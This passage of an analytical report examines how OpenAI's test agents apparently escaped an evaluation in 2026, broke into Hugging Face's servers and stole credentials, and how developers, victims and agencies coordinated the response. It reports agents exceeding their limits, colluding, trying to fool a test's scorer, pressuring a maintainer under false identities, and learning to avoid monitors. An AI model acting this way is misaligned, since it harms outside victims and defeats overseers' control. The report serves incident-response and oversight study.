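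OpenAI thus had a standing team, which detected the problem on 27 June and largely understood what the agents were doing, but then made the wrong decision. In the team's defense, agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack things, so strange network traffic from the test was less alarming than the same traffic would have been from a payroll system. But the first break-in at Hugging Face was still 14 days away, so if the responders had been required to stop any test whose agents were talking to each other without permission, OpenAI would probably have had time to find out why the agents were doing it.

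OpenAI was much quicker to tell JFrog, which makes the package server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. It reported the flaw on 6 July, a day after its responders found the damage. Companies have a familiar routine for such reports, called coordinated disclosure, and reporting a flaw in someone else's product isn't very embarrassing. There was no comparable routine for telling another company that your agents may have broken into its servers.

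### From the break-in to the phone call

| Date | What happened | Who knew what | Whom they contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | At 04:38 UTC, agents obtained the first secrets from a Hugging Face server | OpenAI had not noticed | – |
| 13 July | Agents copied private code, and the intrusion ended | Hugging Face detected an intruder at about this time | Outside forensic specialists and law enforcement, by 16 July |
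| 16 July | Hugging Face published its disclosure | It knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose | Its users and the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked whether the attackers had reached its data | OpenAI thought of itself as a possible victim | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems | OpenAI saw no link with Hugging Face | – |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved | Both companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident | Hugging Face |
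| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public learned the source | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports | The public learned about the earlier warnings | The public |

The published accounts disagree about when the companies first spoke. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai of Reuters, puts it on or around 20 July. Their sources included Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. OpenAI's report dates the customer query to 17 July. Both dates can be right if Wolf meant the first conversation about OpenAI's agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the query under 16 July, but Willison relied on a short conference talk that OpenAI gave in early August, so the date in OpenAI's later written report is probably more reliable.

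The discovery on 20 July was partly luck. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found during its investigation, a request it might have made to any company whose passwords turned up. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server, and an account on an outside storage service that OpenAI had just traced to its own agents.

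Hugging Face's announcement doesn't seem to have helped OpenAI find the source. Satter and colleagues couldn't establish why OpenAI had started looking through its logs that weekend, but OpenAI's report explains it. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server. Responders started shutting down the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's storage systems and took full control of the machine running the package server. It can easily take a person an afternoon to check an alert, find the test that caused it and get it stopped, and these agents could do a great deal in that time.

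AI agents keep running on weekends, when most security staff are off. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, the 5 July alert came on a Sunday, and the attack on Hugging Face started on a Saturday.

It isn't entirely clear who ended the intrusion. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's staff and their AI agents with detecting and stopping it. But many of OpenAI's agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators couldn't determine, and the attack wound down afterwards. Hugging Face still had to close the holes and rebuild its machines, and it might have had a harder time if all the agents had kept running.

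### What Hugging Face's responders lacked

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a response that went well in most respects. The company caught the intruder with a language model it was already using to separate real security alerts from the daily noise. It then gave more than 17,000 recorded actions to AI agents, which reconstructed the attack in hours, where people would usually have needed days.

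Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with models that Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's. The analysis required sending the models the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked such requests. These safeguards can't easily distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

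Hugging Face gives no estimate of the time it lost. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. The alternative is to get permission in advance from a company whose models have safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for approved security teams. FIRST similarly vets new members. A national team could keep a list of vetted responders, and AI companies could agree to accept that list.

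Hugging Face's alerts also seem to have been slow to reach a person that weekend. The company doesn't quite admit this, but it said it had improved them so that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The responders didn't know where the attack came from. They could see the intruder was a set of agents, apparently built on software for security research. They guessed that somebody was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloaded model without any. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents belonged to a developer running a test.

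Hugging Face could repair and protect its own servers without knowing who had attacked them. Not knowing mattered more for everyone else, because OpenAI's tests kept running until 19 July and the agents had also used accounts on other companies' services. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had identified four such accounts in this incident, on four services, and a few more from other tests. Hugging Face could not have drawn up that list, because most of the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

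### What a coordinator could have done

When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, each company had half of the explanation. They had each other's contact details, and Hugging Face had published a fairly good description of the attack the day before. But the disclosure didn't name the package server or the storage account, the details OpenAI would have recognized. Companies often have good reasons to leave out such details, which may identify other victims or reveal to the attacker what investigators know.

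A response team could have passed these details on privately. If Hugging Face had sent them to CERT/CC on 14 July, CERT/CC could have forwarded them to the security staff of ten AI developers under the label AMBER. Few organizations ran large numbers of agents on hacking tests, so ten messages might have reached most of the likely sources. OpenAI's staff could have searched for the name of their own server in a few minutes. If Hugging Face had found that name by 14 July, the two companies could have made the connection about six days earlier, and OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they did further damage on 19 July.

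This is a guess about how people would have behaved. OpenAI's responders had known since 27 June that the agents were misusing the package server, so a message that mentioned it would probably have worried them. At another company, the message might have landed in a crowded inbox, or its reader might not have known that such tests existed. Even a perfect coordinator couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which was over by 14 July.

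Nobody seems to have asked a response team to do this. Neither company's first announcement mentions CISA, CERT/CC or any country's national team. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and a source told Satter and colleagues that the company had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI's report describes work with lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, JFrog, Hugging Face and two AI research organizations. A national team may have helped privately, but none brought the two companies together.

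National teams did spread the news. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) relayed Hugging Face's disclosure to Thai readers on 21 July, five days after it appeared. A later notice, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, added advice for administrators, such as requiring strong authentication on any system reachable from the internet. AusCERT had similarly relayed Microsoft's warning about the flaw that Slammer later used. Relaying warnings is useful, but teams can do it only after someone has published the information.

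### OpenAI's explanation and its promises

OpenAI says it missed the warnings because its agents behaved in ways that didn't fit its existing categories of incident. A security team looks for intruders, and an alignment team studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. Agents that collaborate to break out of a test are a problem for both teams, so either can assume the other is handling it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

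OpenAI promised to add a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure will specify which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, how serious each is, and which teams must take part. It will also establish who may stop a test, isolate a system, approve a restart or coordinate notices to the people affected. These are sensible changes, and they directly address the decision of 27 June. But the procedure, as OpenAI describes it, sets no deadline for notifying a victim and provides for notices "where appropriate."

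OpenAI is also building a tool that lets responders halt a whole type of test across the company, and a system that ends a test automatically if the people on call don't answer an alert quickly. The second is probably more valuable, because it makes stopping the test the default when nobody responds, such as when the engineer on call is asleep. It will also stop some harmless tests, but that matters little because OpenAI can run them again.

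OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring system, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, although it is easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened. But the team had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in, and the agents carried on because the responders didn't think they had to stop them.

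Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of the response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's report, explains much about why the agents acted as they did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read messages from about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI's first announcement had described agents trying to get the test's solutions, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

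But OpenAI set the scope of the review, which left out the early incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation. The investigators' job therefore did not include asking why OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, although METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in the places METR marks.

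In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Other researchers agreed that this looked like a search for weak points but saw no evidence that it had led to a breach, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its August report describes an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a missing file, but the researchers thought the probing went further. OpenAI said it had privately told Hugging Face about Wiedermann-Moeller's findings, which would have been about four months after the event.

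### Time to discover and time to tell

The public usually learns only the total time a notification took, which combines two delays. An operator first has to discover what its agents did, and then it has to tell the victim. Better monitoring shortens the time to discovery, and a duty to report shortens the time from discovery to notification.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, nearly all of the delay was in discovery. Nine days passed between the first theft of secrets and OpenAI's discovery of the likely link. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. An EU-style rule requiring an early warning within 24 hours would not have shortened the delay, because OpenAI already met that deadline.

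The intrusion into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, took place on 18 June. OpenAI found it in August, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Depending on the date in August, discovery took 44 to 74 days and notification another 10 to 40. A 24-hour rule would have removed almost all of the delay in notification, but the government would still have waited at least six weeks. That delay is harder to excuse than the delay in discovery. An operator can honestly fail to notice one agent among thousands, but by August OpenAI knew about the intrusion and had already dealt with the Hugging Face affair, so the question of whom to tell could hardly have been new to it.

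An operator may need a few days to confirm a suspected intrusion and work out which systems its agents touched. A false warning wastes the victim's time and may cause panic. These are fair reasons to mark the first message as provisional, as with the EU's early warnings, but they do little to justify waiting for weeks when the victim could use that time to check its own logs.

Other AI companies have had long delays too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July, which covered misconfigured tests going back to April, at least three months earlier. In September, Google confirmed intrusions from May, more than three months earlier. These gaps don't show whether a company discovered an intrusion late or discovered it early and kept quiet. They also run to the public announcement, and the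 victims may have been told sooner.

Anthropic's disclosures also include a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, which reportedly went unnoticed for 72 days. Victims can find signs of a break-in themselves, as Hugging Face did, but a police department's security software would not flag a false tip, which looks like any other tip. The police could investigate an innocent person because of it. In a case like this, the operator's records may be the only practical way to find out what happened, so the victim's protection depends on how carefully the operator reads them.

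### Who holds the evidence

In 1988 every infected machine held a copy of the Morris worm, so anyone with the skill could take it apart without help from its author. An agent doesn't leave a copy of itself behind, so Hugging Face had only a record of what the intruder did on its servers. The model, its instructions, its written reasoning and the messages in which the agents shared stolen passwords were all at OpenAI. Only OpenAI could see the whole attack, find the other victims and turn the agents off.

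The operator also has reasons to say nothing. A victim may sue it or call the police, as Hugging Face had already done before it knew who was responsible. The incident was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing, according to Satter and colleagues, and news that it had lost control of its agents was unlikely to help. An operator may also have to reveal an unreleased model or admit that its safeguards failed. Lawyers tend to advise a client in this position to establish all the facts before it says anything, but that delay is bad for a victim whose passwords have already been taken.

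OpenAI told Hugging Face about the incident on the day it found the evidence, and it published an unusually detailed report that includes its own bad decisions, so it would be unfair to conclude that it hid the incident. But it had little choice by then, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in, the FBI reportedly knew, and the agents had left traces that outsiders could follow. An incident that no victim has noticed would be a harder test of its willingness to disclose. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents involving its agents only after third parties had reported them publicly.

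Incentives also affect how hard a company looks. Searching months of old logs for damage to third parties takes engineers away from other work, and every discovery creates a new duty to notify someone. A company that doesn't look can truthfully deny knowing about any intrusion. If the reporting deadline runs from when the operator becomes aware of an incident, the rule could slightly discourage it from becoming aware, unless another rule requires it to keep records and check them. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, The Decoder reported. US agencies addressed the reporting of control incidents in guidance that October.

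Punishing companies for what they disclose could make late notification worse. METR's investigators acknowledge that, while writing and negotiating their report, they considered that harsh treatment might deter AI developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this influenced some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions. A publication deadline like CERT/CC's wouldn't solve the problem, because when an agent breaks into a server and the victim doesn't notice, nobody outside the operator knows there is anything to publish.

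## The federal practices of October 2026 and who would respond

The Hugging Face intrusion was one of several in 2026 in which AI agents left a test and got into strangers' computers. On 16 October three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published advice for the companies that run such tests, titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence," or SI. NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests AI models.

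The advice consists of ten voluntary practices, most of which concern what a company should do about its own agents. It is less clear who would coordinate the response to an incident involving several companies or countries.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits their operator set. The limits may define the agent's task or keep people able to oversee it, and they can be implicit. For example, if a company asks an agent to speed up its software tests, the agent mustn't log in to other firms' servers, even if the company didn't say so. An event counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

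The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. In July 2026 the same agents caused a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. A control incident can also happen without a break-in. The agencies' examples include agents that make unauthorized payments or move machinery in ways nobody approved.

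The line between an incident and a near-miss takes some care to apply. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, in which agents took unauthorized actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. He or she refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. It is tempting to call this a near-miss. Under the agencies' definition it was probably a control incident, because the agent had already acted well outside its task. A near-miss would be more like an engineer discovering, an hour before a test, that the agents' machines are connected to the internet. (The British testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 10 in 122 is no guide to how often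 ordinary products misbehave.)

The agencies ask each operator to set its own criteria for incident severity, and they list severity scores as a subject for future work. For now, one company's "level 2" may be another's "level 4," which makes the label less useful to an outsider deciding whether an incident needs an immediate response.

### From drills to notification

The agencies divide the ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The technical advice is mostly to give agents as little access as possible, watch them closely and assume they will find any security hole.

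The agencies advise companies to run drills that cover reporting as well as detection, response and recovery. A drill that ends when the engineers have stopped the agent would leave out the search for the victim's phone number, which took most of the time in the invented payroll exercise. The agencies also want companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. A victim that recognizes a developer's server name in its logs could then alert the developer through that channel.

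The federal practices also recommend independent auditors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. OpenAI did hire one, CrowdStrike, after the July intrusion. But a firm that is good at tracing intruders through a network may have little experience in working out why a model tried to break in, so there is a case for using both kinds of organization.

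National Law Review lists the evidence an operator should keep, as far as an investigation needs it: the model itself, earlier versions saved during training, the test environment, network logs, and actions that the system blocked. Blocked actions can show what an agent was trying to do before it found a way that worked. Logs should have reliable timestamps and resist tampering. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family as the agent might make the same mistakes. Investigators should also check whether similar agents did the same thing.

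The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone, as companies now largely do. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests because there is too much data for people to read.

NIST, NSA and CISA want companies to write shutdown policies in advance. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the triggers: unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with. The affected agents should stop automatically, and similar agents should pause. Under such a policy, OpenAI's responders might have stopped the test on 27 June instead of letting it continue.

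Restarting tests should be harder than stopping them. Senior leaders should let tests resume only when they are satisfied with the risk. Before that, engineers should rebuild from verified copies, check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and test whether the stronger controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying it. The company should also record the decision and the risk it has accepted. A replay might have exposed the weakness that let OpenAI's agents back onto the internet after the 7 July restart, although agents can also find a new way out that a replay would not reveal.

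If an incident happens while a model is still in training, the model can learn from the repair itself. For example, if engineers penalize an agent every time a monitor catches it using a forbidden server, the agent may learn to avoid the monitor instead of staying off the server. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the bad behavior nor make it harder to detect later, advice that has no equivalent in ordinary computer security.

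The last three practices concern disclosure. An operator should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those the agents only passed through to reach something else. It should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. It should make any reports the law requires, such as those to CISA, and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses. These voluntary reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, since other developers wouldn't learn much from a list of compromised machines. Where appropriate, the operator should also inform the public as early as is feasible.

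The practices are voluntary, so the agencies can't penalize an operator that takes 84 days to tell a victim. Lawyers writing in National Law Review still expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and to influence contracts and insurance questionnaires. They sell advice on such matters, but their prediction is sensible. It would help a victim's lawyer to show a court that the defendant hadn't followed ten practices that three federal agencies had recommended.

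### Victims and hijacked agents

The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and he says none of these parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

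Victims can follow NIST's general guide to incident response, and the agencies tell operators to notify victims. But the Mitiga executive is right that late notices create a problem the guide wasn't written for. He says companies typically keep their logs for 90 days. Australia learned about the intrusion into its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, so an organization with that policy would have had six days left to copy the relevant logs. Google took about four months to confirm one of its incidents, and by then the logs would have been gone. Potential victims can protect themselves by keeping logs longer and by writing notification terms into their contracts with AI suppliers. Most victims that summer had no contract with the operator, however, so such terms wouldn't have helped them.

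The other main criticism concerns prompt injection. When an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and say that such actions are not the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model in which somebody has planted a secret trigger.

Separating the two makes sense because they call for different investigations. If a hidden message in an email made the agent steal a file, investigators should look for the person who sent the email. If nobody told it to, they should look at how the developer trained and tested it. But people usually learn the cause late. An identity security specialist at BeyondTrust objected that responders seldom know an agent's intention when the incident happens and have only its account, its permissions and a record of its actions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*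 relays his argument from an article that BeyondTrust sponsored. The company sells tools for managing accounts and permissions, but the objection is still sound, because the engineer on call has to cut the agent off, save its files and warn the victim whether or not there was an email.

So a company would do better to have one playbook for the first hours and decide afterwards which kind of incident it had. The distinction could still distort the record, because if operators send CAISSI only incidents that fit the definition, it will hear less about hijacked agents and may hear nothing about the cases nobody could classify. The Eurasia Review article proposes reports in a common form that record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects, so that countries can compare them. Investigators could fill in most of that form before they knew who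 or what was to blame.

### What NIST plans to write next

On 2 November NIST published Internal Report 8621 on the workshop it held in May. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report mostly collects what participants said, so it is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often those problems occur.

Participants thought that much of the usual procedure fits agents badly. When an intruder takes over a computer, responders can disconnect it. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because it may be working through several tools and online services at once. Responders may have to cancel its passwords and permissions everywhere. Participants also found AI incidents hard to reproduce and wanted contracts to state when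 a supplier must report an incident and how it must respond.

NIST's main plan is to revise its incident response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Part A is easier because responders already know what an attack is. Part B would cover cases such as a hospital's AI assistant recommending the wrong dose with no attacker involved.

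NIST also plans to form a community of people who manage AI incidents, with workshops and tabletop exercises. Task Group 8, a separate group of organizations that develop and test powerful agents, will discuss how to monitor and contain those agents. Members of the group had already commented on the October practices. If the same people keep attending and the victims' side is invited, meetings like these could build the personal ties that FIRST's members found so useful.

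### Who has to be told by law

Suppose a developer in San Francisco finds on a Saturday that one of its agents has copied patient records from a hospital in Lyon. The developer should tell the hospital. It may also have to tell several governments, and their deadlines vary widely.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
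| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
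| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and critical infrastructure | The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to file a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days of a death, and 15 days of other serious harm. In the United States, a Senate bill would make the Pentagon's big AI suppliers report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

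These laws probably would not have helped Hugging Face much, because OpenAI told the company on 20 July, the day OpenAI found the likely link. If each rule had applied to the intrusion, the New York report would have been due on 23 July, the European one on 25 July and the Californian one on 4 August.

Some of the rules might not have applied. California's SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A dispute over whether those conditions were met could outlast the 15-day reporting deadline.

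A more basic limitation is that the reports go to regulators. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare intrusion to California in August, Australia might still have heard nothing until September. The laws could be much more useful to victims if the office that receives a report also had to find and warn them. California's Office of Emergency Services might be able to do this, since it houses the state's cybersecurity center.

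### What AI companies tell each other

The large developers have their own arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about risks from advanced AI. Amazon and Meta had joined the forum by then.

The Frontier Model Forum presented its information-sharing arrangement at NIST's May workshop. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Companies share information continuously so that everyone learns. They report an incident after it happens, usually to a government and usually in one direction. Response means containing the damage and recovering, in real time, with the people affected. Through the Forum, members share information about vulnerabilities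 (such as ways to get around a model's safeguards), threats to the models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

This could help when one developer finds a trick that works on everyone's models. It wouldn't have helped much in July, because Hugging Face held half of the evidence and was not part of the 2025 agreement. A sharing network that includes the likely sources of incidents but not the likely victims can't easily match the evidence each side holds.

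The Forum warned governments against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis, and against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. Its members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. The first warning is also much weaker if the initial report can be provisional. The second is more persuasive, because a company that risks a legal duty every time it asks a competitor for advice will probably ask less often. The Forum also cautioned against treating reporting mandates as a substitute for the ability to respond. Judging by the table above, governments have so far paid more attention to the mandates.

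Federal law protects some of this sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share technical signs of an attack. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since passed short extensions, the latest of which expires in December 2026. Even while in force, the law may not cover everything the October practices recommend sharing. It seems meant to cover details such as the network address an agent attacked from, but it less clearly covers a transcript in which the agent explains why it ignored its instructions, so a cautious lawyer might withhold the transcript.

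### Who would answer in Washington

CISA has the strongest claim to be called first. It already does the work of a national response team, receives reports from companies under attack and belongs to the international network of such teams. But it lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and in August 2026 it still had only an acting director. In May 2026, GitGuardian took about a day to reach someone there who could deal with CISA's own leaked keys.

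CAISSI knows much more about AI models, but it is small and its main job is testing. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish it as the US AI Safety Institute, and it has changed its name twice since. CERT/CC, by comparison, was spending roughly $70 million a year a quarter of a century after its founding. Under the October practices, CAISSI receives voluntary reports, and there could be many of them. Johnson writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have happened over the summer. Somebody would have to read all the reports to find the few that require warning a third party immediately.

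The NSA's center is to receive the same reports. Like the national teams inside intelligence agencies, it may have trouble winning trust abroad. A company in Lyon or Seoul, for example, may not want transcripts of an attack on its systems sent there.

President Trump added another body on 4 October, when he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). It is unclear how the Force would divide the work with CISA in an emergency. The practices published 12 days later direct reports to CISA, CAISSI and the NSA. A head with access to the president could quickly settle a dispute between agencies or push a reluctant company to act, but he is less likely to be the one who locates the administrator on duty at a hospital overnight.

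### A line to Beijing

The hardest call might be to a government that suspects the caller. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese defenders would see an attack from American machines and might well conclude that the NSA was behind it. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the next exchange would take place no later than November. The Chinese statement a day later referred to an "AI Dialogue."

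A channel like this could save time at a dangerous moment because diplomats would already know whom to call, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had a telephone link for such occasions.

The Chinese side would also need a reason to believe the break-in was an accident. The best evidence would be the agent's logs, which belong to the company. Washington could therefore pass on a convincing explanation only after the company had discovered the incident, reported it to the government and agreed to show its records to a foreign rival. Contacts between technical teams might help, as they did in 2004, when Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams exercised together while their governments were barely cooperating.

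### Extend the old teams or build a new one

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, calls on the government to promote incorporating AI incident response into "existing incident response doctrine" in both the public and private sectors. Its measures include adding AI to the standards and equipment of existing response teams and revising CISA's playbooks. It also calls for one new organization, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which operators of critical infrastructure would exchange warnings about threats to AI.

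The main argument for extending the old teams is that they already have the contacts. The victims in 2026 were ordinary organizations dealing with ordinary break-ins, and many already knew how to reach a response team. A hospital can't tell from its logs whether an intruder is a criminal or an AI agent that has left its test environment, so it shouldn't have to choose which of two teams to call. CERT/CC also has reporting forms, a case system and decades of experience working with software makers. The SEI relied on this when it gave AISIRT the same reporting form, as did the White House when it ran Gold Eagle's disclosures through CERT/CC's platform.

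Those who want a separate team for AI incidents can point to incidents that don't look like break-ins. When an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, there was no server to patch, and a computer security team would have had no special skill to offer. Bieringer and colleagues' complaint about established reporting methods applies more strongly to these incidents than to software flaws. A team that works mainly on Windows patches may also give AI too little attention, especially after losing a third of its colleagues.

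One proposal for a separate body is the defense specialist Rebecca Hersman's AI threat fusion center. In American usage, a fusion center is an office where analysts from different agencies pool what they know. This suits threats whose signs are scattered across several organizations. For example, one developer might notice somebody asking about a toxin, another might close an account for buying access under a false name, and an intelligence agency might know who the customer is. None of them would be alarmed by its own information alone. An existing response team, which waits for reports about computers and often lacks access to secret intelligence, could easily miss the connection.

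However, an office that handles secrets tends to be better at collecting information than at sharing it. A classified center might have known whose agents had attacked Hugging Face but been unable to say. Companies might also hesitate to confide in a body close to law enforcement and intelligence. Existing organizations may also resent a new one. EuroCERT closed after two years partly because the teams it was supposed to help thought it competed with them, and an AI center that went around CISA could provoke the same resentment.

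CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes managing AI risk as "a public problem in private hands" (2025), and that applies to either design. The company that ran the agent holds the records, and neither CERT/CC nor a fusion center can read them unless the company hands them over. Critics of the AI companies seem to want a body with more power than a coordinator. CyberScoop has reported on a bill that would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI, which would presumably work more like an accident investigator than like CERT/CC. It could find out why a company missed the warning signs. Companies might then be less open during the next emergency, so it would probably be wise to keep the investigators separate from the people who take emergency calls.

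The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because a fusion center analyzes threats and a response team puts people in touch with one another. Extending the existing teams seems better for the first hours of an incident, when the urgent job is connecting a victim with an operator. A team such as CERT/CC would need staff on duty at night, a current list of the people at each AI developer who can stop an agent, and a few specialists who can read a transcript. DARPA started its first team in 12 days by putting it inside an institute it already funded. A fusion center could take longer to build, because the hospital in Lyon would not have to wait for it to get help.

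## Which steps preparation cannot shorten

Contact lists, playbooks and exercises mostly save time in reaching people and deciding what to do. How much they speed up the whole response depends on the share of the time those two steps take. Suppose the response to an AI incident takes 100 days, including 20 to find the right people and 10 to decide what to do. If preparation removed all 30, the response would still take 70 days, about 1.4 times as fast.

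If preparation can remove at most a share p of the response time, the response can become at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up.

| Share of the time that preparation removes | Days left out of 100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 | 1.1 times |
| 30 percent | 70 | 1.4 times |
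| 50 percent | 50 | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 | 10 times |

Faster contact can speed up a response greatly when reaching someone accounts for nearly all of the delay. GitGuardian needed about 24 hours to reach a person at CISA about its leaked keys, and the files went offline 2 to 8 hours later. If somebody had answered at once, the takedown would have come 4 to 13 times as fast. But CISA then needed more than 48 hours to replace the keys. An instant answer would have made the full response, including replacing the keys, less than 1.5 times as fast.

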